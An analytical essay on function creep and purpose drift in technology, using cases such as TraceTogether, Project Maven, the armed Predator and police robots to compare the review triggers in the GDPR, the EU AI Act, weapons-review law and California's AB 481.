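Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's uses through small changes, none of which anyone treats as needing a decision. People often apply the term to sudden changes too, but a single deliberate change to a new use is repurposing. Misuse is use by someone who has no authority to use the system in that way. Dual use describes the system rather than anyone's conduct. A dual-use system suits two kinds of task, often civilian and military, whether or not its makers designed it for both.

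The killing in Dallas was a leap, because the people involved knew they were deciding something. Jeremy Borchardt's sergeant objected, and the police chief gave his approval. Counting the steps that led to the killing is a less useful test, because the number depends on how finely one describes them. Borchardt had already been using a robot to place charges against doors, so from his position the bomb was another delivery of explosives, larger and with a different target.

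Whether a new use is repurposing or misuse depends on whether someone with authority approved it, and the hardware may be identical in both cases. An officer who bolts a Taser to the department's robot is repurposing it if the chief gave permission and misusing it otherwise. Authority can also be split between a user and an owner, as it was in Dallas if the robot was on loan.

Misuse can also turn into gradual expansion if people tolerate it. The hospital nurses who ask a note-summarizing model which patients to see first are exceeding their authority on the first day. If their manager watches this for six months and says nothing, it seems unfair to call it misuse by the nurses, and the fault becomes the manager's. But the manager's silence is not approval, because nobody has checked whether the model can rank patients safely, so the patients face the same risk as before.

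The term "dual use" causes a different confusion because it refers to what the maker anticipated or what the machine can do, not to what the customer approved. Remotec sold shotguns for its robots, so an armed Andros was consistent with the product it offered. But the use would still be new for a county that bought the robot to handle bombs and later mounted a shotgun on it.

### TraceTogether

Singapore's government released the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones running the app exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stored a record of these encounters for 25 days. A person who tested positive uploaded the record to the health authorities. The government later handed out small tokens that served the same purpose. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the government's digital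 program, assured the public that the data were purely for contact tracing.

On January 4, 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets police demand almost any information, and it had no exception for TraceTogether. By then nearly 80 percent of residents had joined. The next day, Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. He said police had already used the power once, in a murder case.

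Strong public reaction led Parliament to pass a law in February 2021 restricting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The law also made unauthorized use an offense punishable by up to two years in prison.

The case fits Koops's definition almost exactly. Few people had noticed that a health system was also a police system, and when others found out, they contested it. Oddly, no one appears to have decided to expand the system's use. The police power was older than the app, so officials had permission from the first day, although the minister had promised a narrower use than the law allowed. This was not misuse in the legal sense, since the code gave investigators authority, but the people who had installed the app for another reason had not agreed to it.

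The February law took away a power that the police had under the criminal code, but it still allowed detectives access that the minister had promised in June 2020 not to allow. That promise is the better baseline for judging whether the law was a restriction, because it is what people had been told when they joined.

### Project Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven began because American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to apply AI to the footage. The software was meant to pick out objects such as vehicles and people, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. Google, an early contractor, said its technology flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. Thousands of its employees protested anyway in 2018, and Google did not renew the contract.

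Other companies continued the work. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff choose and manage targets. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for American air strikes in the Middle East, on a day when the US struck more than 85 targets. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. By then, Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude model.

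One strike in that war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). These accounts are partly compatible, because software can work as designed and still pass on old information that nobody rechecks. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November 2026, so outsiders could not say how much Maven contributed or whether the same mistake would have happened without it.

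Maven's use changed regardless of the answer. If software mislabels a truck in a video, an analyst watching the same video can correct it, but if the software is helping to produce a list of targets, the same error can kill people unless someone catches it in time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people were presumably working at once, but that rate must still limit how carefully anyone can recheck each target.

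It is debatable whether this counts as drift. Work's memorandum called drone video the project's first task, so he clearly expected others, and later officials openly ordered and paid for the expansion. Maven may therefore have done what its founders hoped. It could still have drifted beyond its approved use if officials approved each addition to the existing system without anyone in authority examining the evidence for choosing targets at this speed. It is unclear from the public record whether anyone did.

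### Why small steps escape notice

Purpose drift happens partly because the money already spent on a system makes a new use of it look free. That money is a sunk cost, which nobody can recover and which should have no bearing on what to do next. The Dona Ana County Sheriff's Office justified buying another Andros partly on the grounds that its existing tools would fit and its staff already knew how to operate one. This was sensible because the tools were still worth having, but the same reasoning applies to a use that nobody planned. Singapore had already paid for TraceTogether when the police wanted data from it. Organizations tend to examine a system most closely when they buy it, so a later use that costs nothing may never be reviewed by anyone responsible for approving or rejecting it.

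People also compare each step with the one before it. Reviewers of surgical mesh did this for decades, and Naarttijärvi traces the same habit through Swedish law. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive surveillance, including court-ordered phone tapping, of foreigners whom it linked to terrorist organizations but could not deport. This usually affected no more than three people a year. Lawmakers acknowledged that it departed seriously from normal legal safeguards and accepted it only because the group was so small. In the late 1980s, after the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme, two official committees considered and rejected further exceptions, which one of them called "out of the question".

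In 2007 the government gave the Swedish Security Service much wider powers of preventive surveillance, citing the 1970s law on foreigners as a precedent. In 2012 law enforcement agencies gained access to stored phone data, including past locations. They could authorize their own requests until 2019, when that power passed to prosecutors after a ruling by the EU's highest court. Lawmakers debated all of this openly, but the transformation was still hard to see because the government had left out the original justification for the 1970s law, which was that it would apply to almost nobody.

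Naarttijärvi distinguishes this widening from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which the purpose stays the same while the protections weaken. When Sweden began intercepting fiber-optic cables for military intelligence in 2008, the police could not direct the collection. In 2013 they gained that power, on condition that they receive no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 the government removed the condition as impractical, though it still barred the police from using the intelligence in criminal investigations. If an approval covers conditions as well as goals, each of these steps changed the approved use. Safeguard rollbacks attract less attention because they are technical and the system seems to be doing the same job.

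Sometimes there is not even a small decision to review. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became a scholar of organizations, studied such a case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Written orders required fighters to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered. Over nearly three years, helicopter crews had started flying in before the sweep because their work required it. They also used a different radio frequency from the fighters and an identification code that was wrong for that area. Each group had adapted the rules to its own work, and the arrangement worked until the fighter pilots saw two helicopters they did not expect.

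Snook called this practical drift, in which local practice slowly separates from written procedure and the workaround becomes the normal way to do the job. The theory explains very well how an approval goes out of date. A reviewer who read only the written orders in the spring of 1994 would have concluded that the fighters always went in first. The theory explains less about purpose than people sometimes assume, because the helicopters were still doing the work their commanders had assigned.

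## When a new use needs a new approval

Practical drift continues until somebody has a reason to review the system again. A review trigger provides that reason by specifying which changes to a system or its use require new approval. European data protection law, the EU's AI Act, the law of war and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons all contain such triggers. American medical regulation mostly has no such trigger for doctors and restricts manufacturers instead.

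An invented case makes these rules easier to compare. A benefits office in an EU country buys an AI system to answer claimants' questions, such as which form to use or when a payment will arrive. The office stores the conversations. A year later, a manager under pressure to reduce fraud has the system read the stored conversations and flag suspicious claimants, such as someone who claims to live alone but keeps writing "we". An investigator examines each flagged claim. The office has only given the system new instructions; nobody has retrained the model or bought anything.

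### Data protection and compatible purposes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids them to use the data later in an incompatible way. Article 6(4) contains the test for compatibility. An organization must consider, "inter alia", five things:

- "any link" between the original purpose and the new one;
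- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they reveal something sensitive such as illness or a criminal conviction;
- the "possible consequences" of the new use for those people;
- "appropriate safeguards", such as encryption.

The EU's highest court made the test more demanding in March 2023. The court requires "a concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new one, as quoted in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing. The new use must also stay within what people could legitimately expect.

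The benefits office would probably fail the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. Both purposes concern benefits, but claimants wrote to get help rather than to give evidence. They depend on the office and may have had no other practical way to ask for help. Some will have mentioned an illness, and being flagged could delay the money they live on. Encryption would do little to address these problems. But the office weighs these factors itself, and Article 6(4) does not require it to ask a regulator first.

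The office could also avoid the Article 6(4) test if people consented, or if the new use rested on a law that is "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" for protecting certain public interests, including preventing crime. A parliament can therefore approve a use that the office could not approve for itself. Britain's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now has an Article 8A, which restates the test as a comparison of an "original purpose" with a "new purpose". Britain goes further in an annex that lists new purposes, including detecting crime, that count as compatible from the start, so a British benefits office might never have to weigh the five factors.

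Two legal scholars quoted in Biega and Finck's *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) predicted that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned" because valuable uses of data often emerge only after collection. Recordings from voice-operated devices, for example, may help predict a speaker's health. Biega and Finck answer that the principle is still workable, and they blame its poor record on weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidance. They see a harder problem in the lack of an efficient way to remove personal data from a trained model. A compatibility test therefore works best before training. Italy's data protection authority faced this problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the data used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the disputed data may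 have remained in the model.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems rather than data. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and public benefits. The supplier, or provider, must manage the risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. The customer, or deployer, has lighter duties.

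Much therefore depends on a system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the "specific context and conditions of use" described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior.

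Suppliers could be tempted to describe their products narrowly in the small print and broadly in the advertising. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to prevent that. Under the draft, if a supplier presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote it. The Commission published the draft for consultation on May 19, 2026, and the guidelines would not bind courts even in final form.

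#### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a customer can take on all the legal duties of a provider in three ways, according to the amended text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a "substantial modification" to one, or "modify the intended purpose" of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

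Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it. This rule cannot apply to the benefits office's first step, because a system for answering questions about forms was never high-risk and never had a conformity assessment.

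The rule on changed purposes applies here. Annex III, in the copy at SpringLex (2024), covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits", or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Its exception for detecting financial fraud belongs to the neighboring entry on credit scores, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* shows, so the office could not rely on it. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, a system that looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and passes the suspicious ones to a human case handler. The Commission classes it as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, even though a person makes the final decision.

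So the office becomes the provider. For this entry in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The law therefore requires a new approval, but the organization that wants the new use grants it. A regulator may check afterward.

What help the office gets depends on how its supplier described the product:

- If the supplier advertised it for any kind of office work and never consistently excluded high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would treat it as high-risk from the start. The supplier would already be the provider, and the rule on changed purposes would not transfer its duties to the office.
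- If the supplier sold it only for customer service and did not mention other uses, the office becomes the provider. The supplier must then help with technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. An amendment of July 2026 spelled out this help and made refusing it punishable by a fine.
- If the supplier clearly specified that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system, the office still becomes the provider, but Article 25(2) frees the supplier from helping.

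Exempting the supplier in the last case seems fair, since it prohibited the use. But an office that ignored the prohibition would have to assess the system with the least information about how it works. The exemption should discourage careful customers from going ahead, but it makes the review worse when a careless customer goes ahead anyway.

#### Employees who change the purpose by themselves

The wording of Article 25 is slightly puzzling. If the intended purpose is what the supplier's documents describe, a customer who never changes those documents seems unable to modify it. The sensible reading is that a customer who sets up a system for a new purpose has stated a purpose of its own. That reading works when a manager orders the change, but less well when no one in charge has decided on it.

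In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers without realizing it. In the article's hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway.

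In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers a less clear-cut case, in which a company gives every employee a general assistant. Its personnel staff rank job applicants by hand, but some ask the assistant to summarize CVs, and others have it systematically compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr thinks it is unclear when this becomes a change of purpose. A low threshold would turn a great many ordinary customers into providers, but if only a formal decision counted, a company could avoid the rule by never making one.

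Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series. These companies would benefit from a high threshold for new approval, and Schnurr warns against reading "substantial modification" broadly. But he also points out that many small updates can add up to a large change, a problem the companies might prefer to leave alone. He suggests that regulators consider periodic reassessments to check whether this has happened.

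The trigger is harder to apply once a system is high-risk. Schnurr imagines a shop chain with software that ranks applicants for junior jobs. Using it to judge existing employees for promotion, with attendance data and a new tool for analyzing videos, would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the same is true if the chain only extends the software to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the score an applicant needs. The answer depends partly on what the supplier foresaw in the first assessment. Suppliers therefore have a reason to make that assessment broad, because the changes it covers don't need another review.

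#### The postponed dates

The benefits office does not have to comply with any of the high-risk rules yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The rules for products and their safety components will apply from August 2, 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

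Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the deadline only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the benefits office starts flagging claimants in 2027, it could have until 2030 to comply. A private employer that starts ranking applicants in 2027 may have no deadline, as long as the system's design doesn't change significantly.

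The text is less clear about an old, unchanged system that is given a high-risk purpose after the deadline. It was not a high-risk system when the deadline passed, so it probably should not qualify for the exemption. But an organization that wanted to delay could argue that it does qualify, because nobody had changed the design.

#### The military exclusion

A change of purpose can also put a system outside the Act's scope. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", with or without modification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that if a police force adopts a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police must make sure that the system complies. If an army adopts a civilian system, the Act does not apply to that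 use.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says national security, which the Act leaves to member states, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. The benefits office could hardly call ordinary fraud a national security matter, but an intelligence agency searching the same conversations for people who finance terrorism might well claim the exclusion.

### Weapons reviews

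When an army adopts a civilian system, the law of war may require a separate legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

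The protocol does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, partly addressed this in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006). The guide advises states to review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and to review an approved weapon again if they later modify it. An unchanged weapon may also need a review when a state joins a treaty that affects it.

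The word "method" extends the rule beyond hardware to ways of fighting. In principle, an army that adopts a new method using equipment it has owned for years must review that method. But commanders change tactics constantly, and neither the protocol nor the guide has a clear threshold for when a tactic becomes a new method. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol also limits the duty to a weapon's normal or expected use, so a state need not foresee every way someone might misuse it. That limit is reasonable, but it means the review covers later uses only if somebody expected them.

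The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

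Under the 2023 text, a version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. This is the most complete trigger of the group because it covers changes to the machine, its job and the conditions around it. A weapon approved for use against ships at sea would need a new review before being used against trucks in a town, even with the same software.

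But the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, and it generally exempts weapons that attack only targets a human operator has selected. Project Maven's software helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons, so its expansion into targeting would probably not require this senior review. The argument for a review is stronger under Article 36, because software that helps decide whom to attack can reasonably count as a means of warfare.

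### Arming the Predator

In 2000 the US Air Force began equipping the Predator, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, with the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile that the Army had developed to destroy tanks. The journalist Richard Whittle tells the story in *Predator* (2014). That autumn the drone, still unarmed, had flown over Afghanistan and sent back video of a tall man in white who was probably Osama bin Laden.

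Arming the Predator with Hellfire missiles raised a legal problem that using it for surveillance had not. In a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union, the United States had given up ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The treaty's definition covered unmanned, winged vehicles that had been tested or deployed to deliver weapons. The Predator took off from the ground, had wings and carried no pilot, so it arguably met the definition once it carried a Hellfire. Government lawyers considered this for months while the Air Force waited to test the missile in flight. At the end of 2000, the lawyers concluded that the Predator was not a missile because it was designed to return and land. A Predator first launched a Hellfire in flight in February 2001.

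Crews had controlled the drone's unarmed flights from an American base in Germany. According to Whittle, lawyers decided that killing someone from there would require the German government's consent, which would have meant telling it about the plan. Engineers therefore found a way to fly the drone from the United States. What Germany had already accepted at the base did not cover the new mission.

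These reviews covered arms control and the rights of an ally, but they did not settle which American official could order the drone to kill a particular person. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes that dispute. "This was new ground," said George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He wanted to know what the chain of command was, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military command. Two of his senior colleagues said that either of them would be happy to pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do it.

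President Bush's senior advisers discussed the armed Predator drone on September 4, 2001, but did not settle whether the CIA or the military would operate it. The September 11 attacks made the matter urgent, and on October 7 a Predator fired a missile in combat over Afghanistan.

The hardware change worked well as a trigger for legal review because nobody could overlook the addition of a missile. Lawyers had to review the change before the first test flight. But they examined the particular rules that the missile made relevant. Tenet's questions about authority were at least as important, and no rule about modified hardware would have prompted them. He raised them because he might have to give the order and was worried about it.

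### Off-label medicine

In the United States, the FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, but a doctor may prescribe it for other conditions, at other doses or to other kinds of patient without anyone approving the new use first. This is called off-label use. The surgeons who trimmed hernia mesh to treat prolapse were using a device off-label.

Doctors have this freedom for good reasons. A doctor knows the patient, has professional duties and can be sued for careless treatment. Many patients, especially children and people with rare diseases, have conditions for which no company will pay for a trial. Waiting for a new approval would leave them without treatment.

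Off-label use is very common, but much of it has weak support. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 national survey to estimate how doctors used 160 common drugs. About 150 million uses, or 21 percent, were off-label, and 73 percent of those had little or no scientific support when each combination of drug and condition was checked against a standard reference work. The treatments may still have worked, but nobody had good evidence that they did. Although the survey is 25 years old, it is a warning against relying on professional judgment alone, even in a profession with long training and strong duties to its patients.

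The law is stricter with manufacturers, which generally may not promote a drug for unapproved uses. Courts have narrowed this restriction by protecting some truthful statements about such uses, but violations can still bring penalties. Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug sold as Neurontin, had the highest share of off-label use in the survey, at 83 percent. In 2004 its maker, Warner-Lambert, agreed to plead guilty to promoting it illegally and to pay more than $430 million.

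This arrangement gives a manufacturer a reason to run a trial, because it can advertise a new use only after that use is approved. The AI Act instead puts most of the pressure on the customer, and a supplier can protect itself by excluding the use. Restricting what suppliers may promote would also be useful for AI, but the freedom that doctors have would not suit the benefits office. An official there can flag ten thousand people in an afternoon. Those people have not agreed to it or discussed the risks with anyone, as a patient can with a doctor, and the official is not trying to help them.

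### The benefits office under each rule

Reading the stored conversations for signs of fraud triggers two of the rules:

| Rule | Does it require a review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 6(4) | Yes, unless claimants consent or a suitable law authorizes the use | The office collected the messages to answer questions and now wants to investigate the people who sent them |
| AI Act, Article 25(1)(c): changed purpose | Yes, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | Flagging claimants for fraud is a high-risk use and answering questions about forms is not |
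| AI Act, Article 25(1)(b): substantial modification | No | The system was not high-risk before, so there was no conformity assessment to depart from |
| Protocol I, Article 36 | No | The system is not a weapon, means or method of warfare |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | The directive covers US weapons with autonomous functions |
| Off-label rule, if it applied to AI | No | The user may choose a new use, although the supplier could not promote it |

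Suppose the office then gives the system to the army, which uses it to search captured messages for suspected insurgents. The AI Act no longer applies, and neither does the GDPR if the work concerns national security. Article 36 might require a review if the flags help decide whom to attack. The US Army would not need senior approval under Directive 3000.09 to use the same software, as long as people selected the targets. Fewer of these rules apply, even though a mistake could now kill someone rather than delay a payment.

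### How each kind of trigger fails

A change of hardware or software is the easiest to detect because it leaves a purchase order or a new version number, which an inspector can check without asking what anyone intended. The EU uses this kind of trigger for general-purpose models, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the computing power. But such a trigger misses the benefits office case, because the model has not changed, and it would also have missed the police use of TraceTogether data. It can also be set off by changes that hardly matter, such as a routine update.

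Looking at one system at a time can also hide a change. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how closely to watch them afterward. The first program's supplier recalibrates it, following a plan that its original assessment covered, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has changed the second program, but the scores it receives now mean something different from those in its own tests, so it may raise the alarm too late.

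Requiring a new approval only when a use changes risk class keeps the number of reviews manageable, because most new uses are harmless and stay in the same class. The weakness is that somebody must define the classes in advance. In the European Commission's examples, summarizing medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits is exempt if the official reviews the reports, while flagging applications for fraud is high-risk. If the official gradually stops reading the reports, the summarizing is no longer exempt, even though the software hasn't changed.

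There is another gap when nurses ask a note-summarizing model which patients to see first. The Commission counts a system that prioritizes patients in an emergency department as high-risk. The same ranking on an ordinary ward is not clearly high-risk, even though patients there can also die if a nurse reaches them too late. Rules on medical devices might still cover it.

A change of purpose is the most relevant trigger for a new approval, since evidence about one use may not support another. It would require a new approval for both the benefits office and the hernia mesh. But it depends on how precisely someone described the original purpose. If the office's contract had said "supporting the administration of benefits", the manager could have argued that finding fraud was part of the job. Somebody also has to notice the change, which is least likely when employees change the purpose a little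 at a time.

Schnurr's periodic reassessment would help with that, because it would happen on a set date whether or not anyone had noticed a change. He proposes it for software updates that accumulate over time, and warns that it would add to the cost of compliance. It would be at least as useful for new uses that accumulate in the same way. Once a year, someone outside the team that runs the system could ask what people now use it for and compare the answers with the original approval. In the benefits office, that would mean asking the investigators where their list of names comes from.

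## Approval by elected bodies: police robots and drones since Dallas

California already requires a yearly check on how police use their equipment, under Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which took effect in 2022. The law also requires a city council or similar body, rather than the police, to approve new uses in a public meeting before they happen. Under such a law, Dallas could have debated bomb-carrying robots before a shooting was under way.

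### What AB 481 requires

The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) lists fifteen categories of "military equipment", including much that never belonged to an army. The first category covers remote-controlled ground vehicles and drones, so it includes even unarmed bomb-disposal robots.

A police department must write a policy that describes each type of equipment, what it can do, its "purposes and authorized uses", and the rules and training for those uses. It must post the draft online at least 30 days before a public hearing. The council, or the county board of supervisors for a sheriff, may approve the policy only if it finds, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians, and that the policy will protect the public's welfare and civil liberties.

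The department needs approval before it buys or borrows equipment, and before its existing equipment is used "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". The EU's AI Act has a similar change-of-purpose trigger, but the benefits office in the earlier example would assess its own new use, whereas a Californian police chief has to persuade politicians. The guidance lists no exception for emergencies.

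Every year the department must report how and why it used each type of equipment, and hold a meeting where residents can ask about it. The council then votes on whether to renew the permission. Departments had to start the approval process by May 1, 2022 for equipment they already owned.

### Two votes in San Francisco

San Francisco's police had 17 robots, 12 of them fully working, and had never attacked anyone with them. According to Mission Local (2022), the department's first draft policy did not mention killing people with robots. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing it for the city's Board of Supervisors, added a line barring the police from using robots as force against anyone. The police replaced that line with one that allowed robots as a deadly force option when lives were at imminent risk and the risk outweighed "any other force option available". Peskin accepted this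 because the police had convinced him that deadly force might sometimes be the only option, and his committee approved the draft unanimously.

On November 29, 2022, the full Board approved a tighter version by 8 votes to 3. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed it, published the wording. Only the chief, the assistant chief or the deputy chief of special operations could authorize a killing. Officers first had to try other kinds of force or de-escalation without success, or evaluate them and conclude that they would not work. The Board rejected Supervisor Hillary Ronen's amendment, which would have required police to try the alternatives rather than only evaluate them.

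Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reported that the police wanted to be able to attach explosives to the robots, not guns. Opponents rallied outside City Hall the following Monday, and more than 50 local organizations signed a letter against the policy. On Tuesday, December 6, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors banned deadly force by robot and sent the question back to committee. EFF counted the vote as 8 to 3 and thanked five supervisors for switching sides, while Fortune called it unanimous. Both are probably right, since Fortune was describing the vote on the whole equipment policy, which by then included the ban. The Board gave that policy final approval on December 13.

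Oakland's police had discussed a device that fires a blank shotgun shell to disable bombs with a jet of water. They acknowledged that in an emergency they could load it with live rounds. They dropped the request in October 2022 after public opposition, but said they hoped to return to it. According to *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022), San Francisco and Oakland were the only California cities where police had publicly discussed robots under the new law. Jennifer Tu, who was tracking the policies for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, told Mission Local that most departments seemed not to have mentioned robots. She suspected that most policies therefore did not rule out robots using force.

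### The case for deciding in advance

The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, argues in *Accountability* that regulation should spell out how police may use robots, rather than leave it to individual discretion. A good reason to set rules in advance is that it allows more time for review. Dallas police devised their plan in 15 to 20 minutes, while California's AB 481 gives the public at least 30 days to read a proposal. Another reason is that it gives a say to the people most exposed to the equipment. In the California Legislature's *AB-481 Law enforcement and state agencies*, lawmakers found that police deploy it more often in low-income Black and Brown communities.

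San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, argued in a department statement for keeping robots as a "last resort option." He said mass violence was becoming more common and the city needed a way to save lives if it happened there. His department gave the Board two examples. The first was the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, in which a man fired on a concert crowd from a hotel room. Supervisor Dean Preston replied that setting off a bomb inside a hotel was probably a bad idea. The second was a suicide bomber, and EFF objected that the robot's bomb might set off the bomber's own.

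These replies show that the examples were poorly chosen, but they don't rule out a suitable case. Dallas police also set off a bomb in a building they had not fully cleared, and that may still have been their least dangerous option. The stronger objection to San Francisco's first policy is that nobody had planned how to carry it out. A police spokesperson told Mission Local that the department had no "specific plan in place" for killing with a robot, because such a case would be rare. The Dallas sergeant had worried most about the size of the charge and the safe distance, and a charge in Maine later brought down a whole house. San Francisco's supervisors were approving a use whose main technical risks the police had not yet studied.

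EFF also worried about mission creep, in which police start using equipment meant for extreme cases in more ordinary ones. AB 481 may even have made this more likely for a few days. The law required the police to write down what their robots were for, and the policy they wrote turned what Dallas police had improvised into a standing permission. But a policy that didn't mention such uses would not have been safer, because police could still do what Dallas did and residents would learn of it afterward.

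The reversal is awkward for those who favor deciding such matters publicly. Some supervisors complained, apparently correctly, that nothing substantive had changed in the week between the votes. Preston said the public had not had enough time to speak, although the draft had been before a committee for weeks. Most people evidently noticed it only after the first vote made the news. An elected body is entitled to change its mind when voters object. Answering to voters gives its decision authority, but it doesn't replace a technical review, and San Francisco had hardly any before either vote.

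### Bans and their exceptions

AB 481 leaves the decision to each council, but other lawmakers have tried to make it themselves. Some states did so early for drones. In 2015, for example, North Dakota banned police drones armed with lethal weapons, but the ban did not cover weapons such as Tasers.

In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, which would have made it an offense to make, modify, sell or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. The bill deliberately had no exception for the police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) reports that he gave the example of robots that use "less-lethal force" to drive armed suspects out of a building. That is a reason to let robots carry tear gas but not a bomb meant to kill, so an exception for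 less-lethal weapons would have met his objection.

Massachusetts's bill, H 5444, included the police exception that California had left out. It would ban anyone from making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot, with prison sentences of 18 months to five years. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or against imminent threats. They would need a warrant to send a robot or drone anywhere an officer would need one to enter. The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1. In June 2026 it was before the Senate's budget committee, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, and the formal session was due to end on July 31. It is unclear whether the Senate acted in time, so the bill shows how such a rule could be written but may not be in force. Robot manufacturers backed the California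 bill and an earlier Massachusetts one because they feared that people would abuse their products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024).

A bill in Montana would have bound everyone, including local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

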